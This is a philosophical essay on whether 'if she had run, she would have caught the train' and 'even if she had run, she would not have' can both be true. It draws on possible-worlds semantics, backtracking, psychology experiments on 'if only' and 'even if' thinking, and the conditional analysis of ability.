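# "If you had tried" and "even if you had tried": counterfactuals about what an agent could have done

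## What do the two sentences say, and why do they seem to conflict?

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes how philosophers have used them to analyse causation, knowledge, ability and rational choice. Much ordinary talk about missed chances also consists of counterfactuals. When somebody did not try to do something, one observer may say that she would have succeeded if she had tried, and another that she would have failed even if she had tried. Each observer seems to state a fact about her, although she never made the attempt.

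Suppose that Nora stood on the stairs to the platform while her train was still in the station. She did not run, and she missed the train. People may then say three things about her:

- "If Nora had run, she would have caught the train" (the if-sentence).
- "Even if Nora had run, she would not have caught the train" (the even-if sentence).
- "Given the past and the laws, she would not have run" (the determinist claim).

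The clause after "if" in a conditional is the antecedent, and the other clause is the consequent. The if-sentence and the even-if sentence have the same antecedent, that Nora runs (R), but opposite consequents. The consequent of the if-sentence is that she catches the train (C), and the consequent of the even-if sentence is that she does not (¬C).

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The determinist claim is therefore about whether R came true, and it doesn't imply anything about what running would have led to. It is easy to mistake for the even-if sentence because "she would not have run" and "she would not have caught the train" have the same verb form. A determinist has every ordinary reason to accept the if-sentence if the doors stayed open for another minute and the stairs take ten seconds at a run, and to accept the even-if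 sentence if the doors locked before Nora reached the stairs.

### Which kind of "if"

Logic textbooks begin with the material conditional, on which "if A, B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in all other cases (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Indicative Conditionals*). Nora did not run, so on this reading both of our sentences are true, and so is "if Nora ran, the station caught fire". All three are vacuously true, because a false antecedent makes the conditional true whatever the consequent. The conflict disappears, but only because the sentences no longer tell us anything about running. Robert Stalnaker made the same complaint in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), using an opinion survey from the time of the Vietnam War. Respondents had to mark as true or false the statement that the United States would use nuclear weapons if China entered the conflict. Being sure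 that China will stay out does not give a respondent a reason to mark it true.

An indicative conditional is about what is the case if something is in fact so. Suppose a colleague finds Nora on the platform after the train has gone and doesn't know whether she ran. He can confidently say, "If Nora ran, she missed the train anyway", because he knows that she missed it and supposing that she ran gives him no reason to doubt this. He may still believe that she would have caught it if she had run. The usual illustration is a pair of conditionals about the Kennedy assassination. Somebody shot Kennedy, so if Oswald did not, someone else did. But it doesn't follow that if Oswald had not shot him, someone else would have. A speaker can also deny the antecedent of a counterfactual and then assert the counterfactual, but doing this with an indicative sounds wrong. For example, "Nora did not run; if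 she had run, she would have caught it" is good English, but "Nora did not run; if she ran, she caught it" is not.

So the fact that Nora missed the train supports the indicative but does not prove the even-if sentence. This is hard to see because the even-if sentence is a semifactual, a counterfactual whose consequent is actually true. Gundersen et al. call a semifactual irrelevant when its antecedent has no bearing on the truth of its consequent, and give the example of a butterfly in Brazil drinking a little more nectar. Nora would certainly have missed her train even if the butterfly had drunk more. The even-if sentence implies that running would have made just as little difference to whether she caught the train, which is a substantial claim about the doors, the stairs and how fast she could run.

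Nelson Goodman and Roderick Chisholm, who wrote early on the subject, thought that semifactuals needed separate treatment. Goodman held that their practical point is to deny a connection between antecedent and consequent. Chisholm paraphrased "Even if you were to sleep all morning, you would be tired" as the denial that a morning's sleep would leave you rested. On that approach the even-if sentence is the negation of the if-sentence, and the conflict needs no further explanation. Stalnaker found this ad hoc, because paraphrasing the counterexamples can save any analysis. He gave both sentences the same form, R > C and R > ¬C, where ">" stands for the counterfactual "if", and used a single rule for ">" to determine how they are related.

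### Truth at the closest worlds

The rule uses possible worlds, that is, complete ways things could have been, with the actual world among them. Stalnaker arrived at it through a suggestion of Frank Ramsey's about belief. To find out whether you accept a conditional, add its antecedent hypothetically to what you believe, make whatever adjustments consistency requires, and check whether the consequent now holds. A possible world does for truth what the adjusted stock of beliefs does for belief. Stalnaker's selection function f takes an antecedent and a world w and returns one world, in which the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs minimally from w. Then:

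**R > C is true at w if and only if C is true at f(R, w).**

"If Nora had run, she would have caught the train" is true if and only if she catches the train in the world most like ours in which she runs. If she had actually run, that world would be our own, since no world is more like ours than ours is, and the sentence would be true or false depending on whether she actually caught the train.

David Lewis points out in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* that nobody can change one fact and hold everything else as it was, so even a minimal difference involves more than one fact. If Nora runs, her pulse rises and the man in front of her probably moves aside. Goodman saw how hard it is to say which facts should change. Nora's missing the train is logically consistent with her having run, but carrying that fact over into the hypothetical situation would automatically make the even-if sentence true,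 for her and for everyone else who ever stood still and missed a train. We should carry over the length of the stairs and the timing of the doors but not the outcome. Goodman could find no way to say which facts to carry over without relying on other counterfactuals.

Stalnaker and Lewis have no formal rule either for which facts carry over. In *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, Lewis (1981) says that the facts about a world, together with linguistic practice and context, order the other worlds by how little they depart from it. His example is whether he would find a penny if he looked in his pocket. If a penny is in there, worlds where the pocket is empty depart from ours needlessly and we may ignore them, so the counterfactual is true. If the pocket is empty, it is still empty in the worlds we consider, so the counterfactual is false. Practice and context usually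 leave the ordering partly unsettled, but Lewis thought this vagueness harmless because counterfactuals are correspondingly vague.

He did object to Stalnaker's assumption that there is always exactly one closest world. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Nothing need favour either answer. There may also be no closest world at all. Consider worlds in which Lewis is over seven feet tall. For every such world there is another in which he exceeds seven feet by half as much, and which is to that extent closer to ours. His own truth condition therefore compares worlds without looking for a winner. (Lewis writes □→ where Stalnaker writes >; the corner will do for both.)

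**R > C is true at w if and only if either (i) there is no accessible world in which R holds, or (ii) some accessible world in which R and C both hold is closer to w than every accessible world in which R holds and C does not.**

The "accessible" worlds are those included in the comparison. If there are closest worlds in which Nora runs, clause (ii) simply means that she catches the train in all of them.

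Clause (i) allows vacuous truth again, but in far fewer cases than the material conditional did, because the antecedent must be false at every accessible world, not just at the actual one. By this clause, "If Nora had both run and not run, she would have caught the train" is true, and so is the same sentence with "missed" in place of "caught". Stalnaker gets the same result by adding an absurd world, in which every sentence is true, and letting f select it only when the antecedent is impossible. Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are called counterpossibles, and not everyone accepts that they are all true. In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson grants that some of them look false, but he defends the orthodox view and attributes this appearance to a fallible rule of thumb that people use to judge conditionals.

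### Why they exclude each other

Now suppose that running was possible, meaning that Nora runs in at least one accessible world, and keep the ordering of worlds fixed. Suppose also that both sentences are true. Clause (i) does not apply, so each must be true by clause (ii).

1. Since the if-sentence is true, there is a world u in which Nora runs and catches the train, and u is closer than every world in which she runs and misses it.
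2. Since the even-if sentence is true, there is a world v in which she runs and misses the train, and v is closer than every world in which she runs and catches it.
3. By step 1, u is closer than v. By step 2, v is closer than u.

No ordering allows step 3, so at most one of the sentences is true. Stalnaker's rule gives a shorter argument. It evaluates the consequents of both sentences at the same world, f(R, w), so if both sentences were true, Nora would catch the train and miss it there. That can happen only in the absurd world, which f does not select when the antecedent is possible.

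The result depends little on the notion of similarity. The strict analysis, the main rival to these theories, counts a counterfactual as true when the consequent holds at every accessible world where the antecedent is true, however similar that world is to the actual one. On this analysis, if both sentences were true, Nora would both catch and miss the train in any accessible world where she runs.

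Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about whether both sentences can be false. Suppose the guard would have seen Nora running, and that worlds where he then holds the doors are exactly as close as worlds where he does not. On Lewis's theory, both sentences are false, and the correct thing to say is that she might have caught the train and might have missed it. Stalnaker instead treats the ordering of these worlds as unsettled. Each way of settling it makes exactly one of the two sentences true, and until it is settled, it is indeterminate which. The two theories therefore differ on what someone who denies the if-sentence is committed to. Stalnaker holds that, if the antecedent is possible, denying a counterfactual is equivalent to asserting the one with the opposite consequent, so the denier is committed to the even-if sentence. On Lewis's theory, the denier can make only the weaker claim that "she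 might have missed it all the same". Lewis notes that this difference is easy to miss in English, because a "not" meant to negate the whole conditional tends to be read as negating only the consequent.

One easily overlooked condition on the proof is that both sentences must have the same antecedent. "If Nora had run and slipped on the second step, she would not have caught the train" is compatible with the if-sentence, because the closest worlds where she runs need not be worlds where she slips.

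The other is the meaning of "possible". A determinist might compare only worlds that share both our past and our laws. If determinism is true, Nora runs in none of them, and both sentences are vacuously true. That would make them consistent, but it would also make every other conditional about what would have followed from her running true, which is a serious drawback. Lewis does not restrict the worlds in this way. Even when the past and the laws determined an antecedent to be false, he finds worlds where it holds. Some of them have a different past, and others depart from our laws in a small way shortly before the event (a "small miracle", in his later vocabulary). The exclusion proof requires only that at least one such world count as possible.

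### The open courses and the one that occurs

While the train is still standing there, Nora can deliberate about what to do. To do this, she has to treat running and staying put as things she might do, and consider what each would lead to. A complete physical description of the same minute includes only one of these, staying put. If determinism is true, a full description of the previous day, together with the laws, already implies that she stays. This is not yet a contradiction, because the physical description specifies which option she takes, and she can compare the options without knowing that.

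Philosophers disagree about whether deliberation needs more than this. On a standard view, a free choice requires the ability to do otherwise, and incompatibilists conclude that determinism rules out free choice. Compatibilists reply either that choice doesn't require this ability or that the ability is consistent with determinism. What "she could have run" means is therefore a separate question, which we can't answer just from the form of either of our two sentences.

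The counterfactuals are still useful in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in which people who thought counterfactually about an event to make plans did better in similar situations later. People who dwelt on how things could have been worse, or who did not think counterfactually, did not improve. If Nora accepts the if-sentence, she has a reason to run next time, whereas the even-if sentence would give her a reason to leave home earlier.

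If the proof applies to that morning, Nora can hardly take both lessons from it. Yet two people who watched her from the platform might each assert a different one of the sentences and support it with true facts. One might point to the open doors, and the other to Nora's habit of never hurrying. If they are using the same ordering of worlds, at least one of them is wrong. But context helps to fix the ordering, and they may be holding different facts constant, which raises the question of whether both can be right.

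## Can both sentences be true of the same agent?

The observer who points to the open doors reasons forward from the supposition that Nora ran. She had time to reach the doors, so she would have caught the train if she had run. The other observer, who has known her for years, replies that Nora never hurries unless she sees the doors closing. He infers that if she had run, the doors would already have been closing, so even if she had run, she would not have caught the train.

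Suppose both observers are right about the facts, so the doors were open and Nora runs only for closing doors. These facts imply that she did not run, so anyone who supposes that she ran must give up one of them. The first observer keeps the doors open and supposes that Nora acted out of character, while her friend keeps Nora's character fixed and supposes that the doors were closing. Goodman could find no rule for such choices that did not rely on other counterfactuals. Most theorists now think that context is the key to the problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

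### Holding different facts fixed

In an example from 1960, W. V. Quine imagines Julius Caesar in charge during the Korean War. If people are discussing Caesar's brutality, it is natural to say that he would have used the atom bomb. If they are discussing his choice of weapons, it may be better to say that he would have used catapults. Speakers can give either answer without making a historical mistake.

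Nora's case allows the same variation. Suppose she is carrying a heavy suitcase on the stairs. Two colleagues discussing how much she packs will imagine her running with it, and they may rightly say that even if she had run, she would not have caught the train. Two others discussing how badly she wanted to be on the train may imagine her leaving the suitcase behind, and they may rightly say that if she had run, she would have caught the train.

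The exclusion proof assumes a single ordering of worlds. It therefore still holds within each conversation but does not apply across the two, because worlds where Nora drops the suitcase are close in one ordering and remote in the other. Similarly, two people facing each other across a station hall can truly say "the ticket office is on the left" and "the ticket office is on the right" without disagreeing about where it is. The colleagues can show that they agree by mentioning the suitcase: "If she had run with it she would have missed the train, and if she had run without it she would have caught it." These two conditionals no longer appear to conflict because their antecedents differ.

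### Working back from the antecedent

Nora's friend asked what would have led her to run, changed the earlier facts to fit, and only then worked out whether she would have caught the train. This is called backtracking. Lewis (1979) illustrates it with a case from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel. If he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack, who is usually generous, would help.

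Lewis thinks that at that stage of the argument we may rightly be persuaded that there would have been no quarrel, but that we easily slip back into assuming the quarrel took place. He therefore treats backtracking as a legitimate but unusual way to understand a counterfactual.

Khoo's *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited* adapts a case from Frank Jackson. Your friend Smith stands on the roof of a twenty-storey building with bare concrete below. He is rational, he doesn't want to die, and he can see there is no net. He climbs down, and you say with relief that if he had jumped, he would have died. Beth, a bystander, objects that, given what we know about Smith, he would have jumped only if there had been a net to catch him, so if he had jumped, he would have lived.

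Khoo accepts that each sentence has a reading on which it is true, and describes a procedure for each reading. For the ordinary reading, we insert the jump into the actual course of events and see what follows. The concrete is still below Smith, so he dies. For the backtracking reading, we first work out the circumstances in which Smith would have jumped. Those include a net below him, so he lives.

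He also argues that the ordinary reading is the default. Beth's argument, however good, doesn't make your earlier fear or your relief inappropriate, and both make sense only if the jump would have killed him. Similarly, Nora's regret is still appropriate after her friend's argument about her habits. The argument is no consolation to her, because the doors were in fact open and she was ten seconds away.

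Khoo observes that speakers usually move from the default to the backtracking reading by first stating a conditional that runs backwards in time. Beth says that there would already have been a net, and Nora's friend says that the doors would already have been closing. An experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues (2013), which Khoo reports, supports this. In it, an event A causes both B and C, either of which is enough to cause D, and all four events happen. Someone who reasons forwards from the absence of B will conclude that D would still have happened, because C would have caused it. Someone who reasons backwards will take the absence of B to suggest that A was absent too, in which case neither C nor D would have happened.

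Participants answered on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). The average was 0.5 among those who got this question first and 0 among those who were first asked whether A would have happened without B (p = .01). The order of the questions affected how people understood the conditional, even though its wording stayed the same. But an average of 0 is well above −1, so the earlier question didn't lead everyone in the second group to backtrack.

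It is less clear how a closest-world theory should handle the backtracking reading. For the ordinary reading, Lewis allows a small miracle shortly before Smith jumps, so the earlier past stays the same. Khoo considers an ordering in which avoiding miracles matters more than preserving the past. If determinism is true, every world where Smith jumps without a miracle has a different history all the way back. In some of these worlds Smith grew up depressed and jumps because he wants to die, so it no longer follows that there is a net. Beth needs some backtracking, but far less than this. On Khoo's own theory, context supplies a past time at which alternative histories branch off and a set of salient propositions that helps select among them. For the observer who points to the doors, the histories branch when Nora is already on the stairs. For Nora's friend, they branch earlier, before the state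 of the doors is settled, and Nora's habit is among the salient propositions.

So the friend's sentence, as he means it, and the first observer's can both be true, because the two speakers are answering different questions. The friend is considering what running would have led to, while the observer is considering what else would have been the case if Nora had been running, which is a good question for someone trying to reconstruct the morning from a glimpse of her on the stairs.

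### "If she had run and tripped"

Two counterfactuals with opposite consequents can also both be true when one antecedent adds a detail to the other. For example, it makes sense to say, "If Nora had run, she would have caught the train; but if she had run and tripped, she would have missed it." Philosophers call such a series a Sobel sequence, after Howard Sobel, and it can be extended indefinitely. If I had been an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race; if I had been an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have lost; and if I had been an Olympic athlete with a broken leg racing against snails, I would have won.

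The closest-world theory lets both sentences be true in a single context, as it did in the example where Nora slipped on the second step. On the strict analysis, the first sentence is true only if she catches the train in every accessible world where she runs. That includes every accessible world where she runs and trips, so the second sentence can be true only vacuously, if there are no accessible worlds where she runs and trips. Lewis rejected the strict analysis for this reason.

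But now reverse the order: "If Nora had run and tripped, she would have missed the train; but if she had run, she would have caught it." This sounds wrong, and the closest-world theory by itself gives no reason why it should, since the order of two sentences makes no difference to the closeness of worlds. Kai von Fintel (2001) and Anthony Gillies (2007) took this as evidence for a new version of the strict analysis, in which counterfactuals change the context as people utter them. Von Fintel's version works as follows:

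1. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds at every world in the current domain where its antecedent holds.
2. If the domain contains no world where the antecedent holds, uttering the counterfactual enlarges the domain until it does.
3. "If Nora had run" brings in only the closest worlds where she runs, and she catches the train in all of them. "If she had run and tripped" then brings in some more distant worlds, and she misses it in those. Each sentence is true when someone utters it.
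4. In the reverse order, the worlds where she trips are in the domain from the start. "If she had run, she would have caught it" now covers them too, and is false.

On this account, no single domain makes both sentences true in a non-vacuous way. The domain has to grow between them.

Moss (2012), in *On the Pragmatics of Counterfactuals*, defends the older theory. In her view both sentences can be true, in either order, without any change in the ordering of worlds. She thinks the reverse order goes wrong because the speaker asserts something irresponsibly. For example, if you see what seems to be a zebra at the zoo, you may reasonably say that it was born with stripes. If somebody has just mentioned that cleverly disguised mules are not born with stripes, saying so is no longer reasonable unless you can rule out that this is such a mule, even though nothing about the animal has changed. Moss's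 general principle is that it is irresponsible to assert something incompatible with a salient possibility that you cannot rule out.

To apply the principle to Nora, we need a possibility that conflicts with the if-sentence. The relevant one is that if she had run, she *might* have tripped. On Lewis's account of "might", this means that she trips in at least one of the closest worlds where she runs. A remote world where she trips isn't enough. We have agreed that she misses the train in the closest worlds where she runs and trips. So if she might have tripped, she misses the train in at least one of the closest worlds where she runs, and the if-sentence is false. A speaker who has just brought up tripping usually can't rule this out, and so shouldn't go on to assert the if-sentence, although it may well be true. Moss also argues that some reversed sequences are acceptable, which her principle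 allows. If we knew that the stairs had a handrail and a rubber surface and that Nora was very sure-footed, the reversed pair would sound much better.

The dispute continues. Sennet and Fisher (2026) offer counterexamples to von Fintel's semantics and argue that Lewis's theory, with pragmatic principles like Moss's, accounts for such judgements at least as well. Who is right matters little for Nora's case. Von Fintel's enlarged domain contains worlds where she runs and catches the train as well as worlds where she trips and misses it, so the even-if sentence is no more true there than the if-sentence. Saying "but she might have tripped" gives us a reason to be less sure that she would have caught the train, but it does not show that she would have missed it.

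### Two good informants

Opposed indicative conditionals can also be reconciled, but in a different way, as Allan Gibbard's famous 1981 story of Sly Pete shows. Pete is playing poker against a Mr Stone and must either call or fold. Zack has seen Stone's hand and signalled it to Pete. Jack has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is lower. Everyone then has to leave the room, so neither Zack nor Jack sees what Pete does. Zack knows that Pete wants to win and that Pete knows Stone's hand, so he reports, "If Pete called, he won." Jack reports, "If Pete called, he lost." Neither man is mistaken, and someone who trusts both can work out that Pete folded.

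A similar thing could happen at the station. Suppose this time that the doors locked early. The guard knows this, and knows that nobody on the stairs could have reached the train, but he didn't see Nora. Her sister knows that Nora had a clear view of the doors and would run only if she could catch the train. Afterwards, the guard says, "If Nora ran, she missed the train", and the sister says, "If Nora ran, she caught it." Each has excellent grounds. When they share what they know, they will conclude that she didn't run, and neither will have any further use for an indicative conditional about what happened if she did.

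Dorothy Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, makes Gibbard's point with a simpler case. You and I know that X, Y or Z did it. I find out that it wasn't Y, and you find out that it wasn't Z. I accept "If X didn't do it, Z did" and reject "If X didn't do it, Y did", and you do the opposite. If we pooled our information, we would know that X did it. Edgington concludes that there is no objective fact for our beliefs in conditionals of this sort to match. She holds that a conditional belief is a degree of confidence in the consequent, supposing the antecedent, and that conditionals have no truth conditions. On that view, the guard and the sister both judge well, but it would be wrong to say that they speak truly.

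Edgington extends her view to counterfactuals, but this doesn't make room for both of our original sentences, at least for one person at one time. If P(C | R) is the probability that Nora catches the train on the supposition that she runs, then P(C | R) + P(¬C | R) = 1. Anyone who is 90 per cent confident of the if-sentence should therefore be only 10 per cent confident of the even-if sentence. For counterfactuals, the relevant probability is normally how likely the consequent was at some earlier time, given the antecedent, rather than the speaker's current probability. Speakers can be right or wrong about that earlier probability.

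Once everyone knows that Pete folded, the natural counterfactual is "If Pete had called, he would have lost", because the hands were already fixed. Zack can defend the opposite counterfactual only by saying that Pete would have called only with a better hand. That defense infers an earlier fact from a later act, as did the inference that there would have been a net under Smith. Nora's sister is in the same position as Zack, because the doors had already locked and the even-if sentence is therefore true on the ordinary reading.

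Mixing the two kinds of conditional doesn't help either. Nora's colleague on the platform could consistently accept both the if-sentence and his indicative, but the indicative is not the even-if sentence.

### True for no reason

The remaining case is vacuous truth. If running were impossible in the relevant sense, both sentences would be true on the standard theories, in a single context, with the same antecedent and the same kind of "if". None of the other cases has all these features. The context changes in the suitcase and backtracking friend cases, the antecedent changes in the Sobel sequence, and the informants use indicatives that rest on different evidence.

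Strictly speaking, then, this exact pair can be true together only vacuously. That is of little use, since every other conditional about Nora's running would also be true. She had working legs and a clear staircase, and ordinary conversation counts her running as possible. When people make the same supposition and hold the same facts fixed, at most one of the two sentences can be both informative and true.

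### What "even" adds

Both sentences have been treated as having the same form, but the word "even" adds a suggestion about the agent's other options. "Even if Nora had run, she would have missed the train" presents running as one of the more promising things she could have done, and so suggests that less promising things would have failed too. "Even if Nora had sat down on the stairs, she would have missed the train" is odd because sitting down was never going to help.

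Philosophers disagree about which expression best marks a semifactual. Jonathan Bennett argued for "even if", while Stephen Barker prefers "still", as in "If she had run, she would still have missed it".

Neither word changes which worlds we look at. Nora stood still and missed the train. The closest world where she doesn't run is therefore the actual one, so "If Nora had not run, she would have missed it" (¬R > ¬C) is true. Combined with the if-sentence, this implies that whether she catches the train depends on whether she runs, while combined with the even-if sentence, it implies that she misses it either way.

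Conversely, it may seem that if something is irrelevant to an actual outcome, the outcome would have been the same even with it. Ordinary judgements about chance events support this idea. In Sidney Morgenbesser's example, somebody tosses a coin and offers you a bet on heads while it is in the air. You decline, and it lands heads. We say that you would have won if you had bet, because your betting would have made no difference to the coin.

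In *Counterfactuals, irrelevant semifactuals and the $1.000.000 bet*, Gundersen and Kallestrup (2023) show that this harmless-looking principle easily leads to an absurd result. Let M be the fact that Nora missed the train, and let A be any proposition.

1. If M is true and A is irrelevant to M, then A > M. (This is the harmless principle.)
2. A is relevant to M if and only if A > M and ¬A > ¬M are both true. (This follows Lewis's account of causal dependence.)
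3. Suppose that M is true but A > M is false.
4. Then the two conditionals in step 2 are not both true, so A is irrelevant to M.
5. By step 1, A > M is true after all, which contradicts step 3.

So if M is true, A > M is true for every A. Nora would have missed the train even if she had run, even if the driver had waited for her, and even if she had boarded at the previous station. In the article's example, you would have read its opening sentence even if somebody had offered you a million dollars not to.

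To see the problem, let A be "Nora runs" and suppose the doors stay open. Running would then have prevented her from missing the train, so R > M is false. But by the test in step 2, the falsity of R > M is enough to make running irrelevant. Gundersen and Kallestrup consider a stricter test, on which A is irrelevant only if both conditionals are false, and prove the same absurd result from it.

They also discuss the objection that the relevant notion is prevention, where A prevents M if and only if A > ¬M and ¬A > M are both true. This definition works much better for Nora. The second conditional is automatically true, as we have seen, so running fails to prevent her missing the train exactly when the if-sentence is false. The harmless principle then implies only that the even-if sentence is true if the if-sentence is false. Stalnaker accepts this whenever running is possible. Lewis doesn't,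 because of cases like the guard who might or might not have held the doors. But the position is respectable and very different from the million-dollar result.

Gundersen and Kallestrup favour distinguishing two readings of "You would have read the sentence if the butterfly had fed". On one, it implies that the butterfly made a causal difference, and it is false. On the other, it is an irrelevant semifactual, and it is true. They describe this as a sketch and leave the semantics for another occasion. But their distinction doesn't allow both sentences about Nora to be true. If the if-sentence is true, running would have made a difference, so the even-if sentence can't be an irrelevant semifactual.

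### What people do with "if only" and "even if"

In a psychology experiment reported in *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) asked 117 students to complete sentences on behalf of characters whose choice from a menu had gone wrong. One character, Philip, orders an ice-cream sundae and has an allergic reaction. In some versions, only one of the other two sundaes contained the ingredient he reacted to. The students' "if only" thoughts then mostly concerned the sundae that would have spared him (58 per cent, against 8 per cent for the harmful one), while their "even if" thoughts mostly concerned the sundae that would also have made him ill (54 per cent, against 15 per cent for the safe one). So people can easily produce both kinds of thought about a single misfortune, but they do it by varying the antecedent, whereas the two sentences about Nora conflict because both are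 about running.

In their other experiment, McCloy and Byrne asked 367 students to imagine being an Olympic runner who takes a well-known painkiller for a sprained ankle, suffers from its side effects and misses a medal by a tenth of a second. A newer drug had been available. At the end of the story, some students learned that the newer drug had no side effects, some learned that it had the same ones, and the rest learned nothing about its side effects. The students then completed a thought beginning "if only", completed one beginning "even if", or did neither, which gave nine groups of about forty. Finally, they rated from 1 to 9 how far the decision had caused the failure, how much they regretted it, how bad they felt and how much they blamed themselves.

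| Condition | Cause | Regret | Feeling bad | Self-blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed "even if" | 4.82 | 5.29 | 6.68 | 4.85 |
| Completed "if only" | 5.23 | 5.36 | 7.29 | 5.35 |
| Completed neither | 5.67 | 5.88 | 7.30 | 5.25 |
| Newer drug had the same side effects | 4.26 | 4.08 | 7.07 | 4.99 |
| Newer drug had no side effects | 6.23 | 6.78 | 7.06 | 5.25 |
| No information about newer drug | 5.25 | 5.73 | 7.16 | 5.24 |

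Completing an "even if" thought reduced the ratings for cause and for feeling bad, compared with completing neither. Completing an "if only" thought did not reliably raise any of the ratings, so the article's abstract is misleading when it reports that generating "if only" thoughts increases regret. Regret rose when the students learned that the other drug would have been fine, and fell by more than a point and a half when they learned that it would have been just as bad. Regret seems to have depended mainly on what the students believed about the alternative, and much less on which words they had to start a sentence with. If Nora reacts in the same way, learning that the doors had already locked should reduce her regret about standing still much more than repeating "even if I had run" to herself would.

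Self-blame did not change reliably in any condition. Boninger and colleagues (1994), who devised the story, had found that it did, but McCloy and Byrne could not reproduce this with the same scenario and a similar group of students. There is better evidence that counterfactuals affect how much people blame others. Branscombe and colleagues (1996) had participants rewrite an account of a crime. Participants blamed a person more if changing that person's actions had changed the outcome than if the outcome had stayed the same.

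Mandel (2003) wrote that nobody had directly tested whether thinking about what might have happened affects people's judgements more than thinking about what did happen. He considered the runner experiment the closest attempt, but the students in it who completed neither sentence were not asked to think about the facts instead. Parkinson and Byrne (2017), in *Counterfactual and Semi-factual Thoughts in Moral Judgements about Failed Attempts to Harm*, later included this comparison in a study of judgements about people who try to hurt someone and fail. Participants assigned more blame and punishment when they imagined how things could have turned out worse than when they imagined how things could have turned out the same or thought only about what had happened. The effect appeared when participants believed that the attacker had no reason for the attempt, but not when the attacker had a reason.

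## What does it mean that she could have done otherwise?

If we regret that Nora stayed on the stairs, or blame her for it, we assume that she could have run. A determinist seems to have to deny this, since on their view the past and the laws of nature fixed that she would stay. G. E. Moore replied in his *Ethics* (1912) that "could" has more than one sense, and that in a very common sense a determinist can agree that she could have run.

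*Ifs and Cans* (Austin 1956) retraces Moore's argument. One morning Moore could have walked a mile in twenty minutes but could not have run two miles in five, and he did neither. If nothing could ever have happened except what did happen, the two feats would not differ in this way, but they plainly do. Moore suggested that the difference lies in a conditional. He would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but he would not have run two miles in five minutes even if he had chosen to.

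This is the conditional analysis of ability. Later writers mostly preferred "tried" to "chosen". With T for "Nora tries to run", and R and ">" as before:

**Nora could have run if and only if T > R.**

If Nora had tried to catch the train, the causes of her next action would have been different, so a determinist should expect her to have acted differently. A. J. Ayer and other compatibilists concluded that people can have the ability to do otherwise even if determinism is true. The analysis also links "could" to the if-sentence, so that Nora could have caught the train if she would have caught it had she tried. From where she stood, trying would have meant running.

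### The biscuits and the putt

Austin thought Moore had mistaken the kind of "if" involved. "If I ran, I panted" implies that if I did not pant, I did not run, but it doesn't imply that I panted. "I can if I choose" does imply that I can, but not that if I can't, I don't choose to. Austin compared it with "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether or not you want them. Similarly, "Nora could have run if she had chosen" already implies that she could have run, and the if-clause only raises the question of whether she wanted to.

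He also noticed that the English "could have" can translate two Latin forms. *Potui* means "I was in a position to", and *potuissem* means "I would have been in a position to", which needs a condition to complete it. A Roman would use *potui* for "I could have run, but I didn't bother", and *potuissem* for "I could have run if I had left my suitcase at home".

None of this refutes the more careful proposal that "she could have done it" contains no hidden if-clause but still means the same as "she would have succeeded if she had tried". Austin granted that this proposal has some plausibility and answered it in a footnote.

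In the footnote he misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in conditions exactly as they were, not that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try, or if conditions had been different. Further putts may confirm his belief. Under the closest-world rule, because he did try, the closest world in which he tries is the actual one, where the ball stays out. The conditional "if he had tried, he would have holed it" is therefore false, and by the conditional analysis he could not have holed it.

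The natural objection is that something must have caused the miss, perhaps a twitch of the wrist, and that the golfer could not have holed the putt with that twitch. Austin attributed this objection to a modern belief that everything has an explanation. He thought the traditional idea of an ability allows it to fail occasionally for no reason. But golfers who believe that such twitches cause misses still say "I could have holed that", so they can hardly mean that success was possible with every detail held fixed. They seem to mean that the putt was well within their skill.

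Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, accepts the example and gives up the part of the analysis that says the ability requires the conditional to be true. He still holds that the truth of the conditional is enough for the ability. Accident, interference and weakness of will can stop someone from doing what they chose to do even if determinism is true, he argues, so nobody should have expected choices always to lead to the chosen actions. He adds that incompatibilists mainly deny that the conditional is enough for the ability, and the putt has no bearing on that dispute.

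After this concession, the analysis gives only a sufficient condition for ability, so it no longer tells us when somebody could *not* have done something. The concession also weakens the connection between the even-if sentence and inability. Suppose Nora catches trains from these stairs nineteen times out of twenty, but this morning she would have misjudged the last step. Then even if she had run, she would not have caught the train. But if the golfer is right about his putt, she still could have caught it.

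### Unable to try

Roderick Chisholm (1964) and Keith Lehrer (1968) attacked the claim that Schlosser keeps, that an agent can do whatever she would do if she tried. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, retell Lehrer's example with a woman called Mary, who has a pathological phobia of red sweets because they remind her of drops of blood. Somebody offers her a bowl of them. In the closest world where she tries to take one, she has lost her phobia, so she takes it. It is therefore true that Mary would take a sweet if she tried, but she can't take one, because her phobia makes her unable to try.

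In a similar case, Nora has been so terrified of stairs since a bad fall that she cannot begin to run on them. Her legs are sound, and in the closest world where she tries to run, she is not terrified and she runs. A table with four versions of Nora shows what goes wrong.

| Version of Nora | Could she try to run? | T > R | Verdict of the analysis | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Yes | True | Could have run | Could have run |
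| Broken leg | Yes | False | Could not | Could not |
| Terror of stairs | No | True | **Could have run** | **Could not** |
| Terror and broken leg | No | False | Could not | Could not |

The conditional T > R has the same truth value for the healthy Nora and the terrified one, so an analysis that consists of this conditional alone gives both the same verdict, even though only the healthy Nora could have run. The sentence "If you had run, you would have caught the train" doesn't distinguish them either. It may be true of the terrified Nora and still be unfair as a reproach to her.

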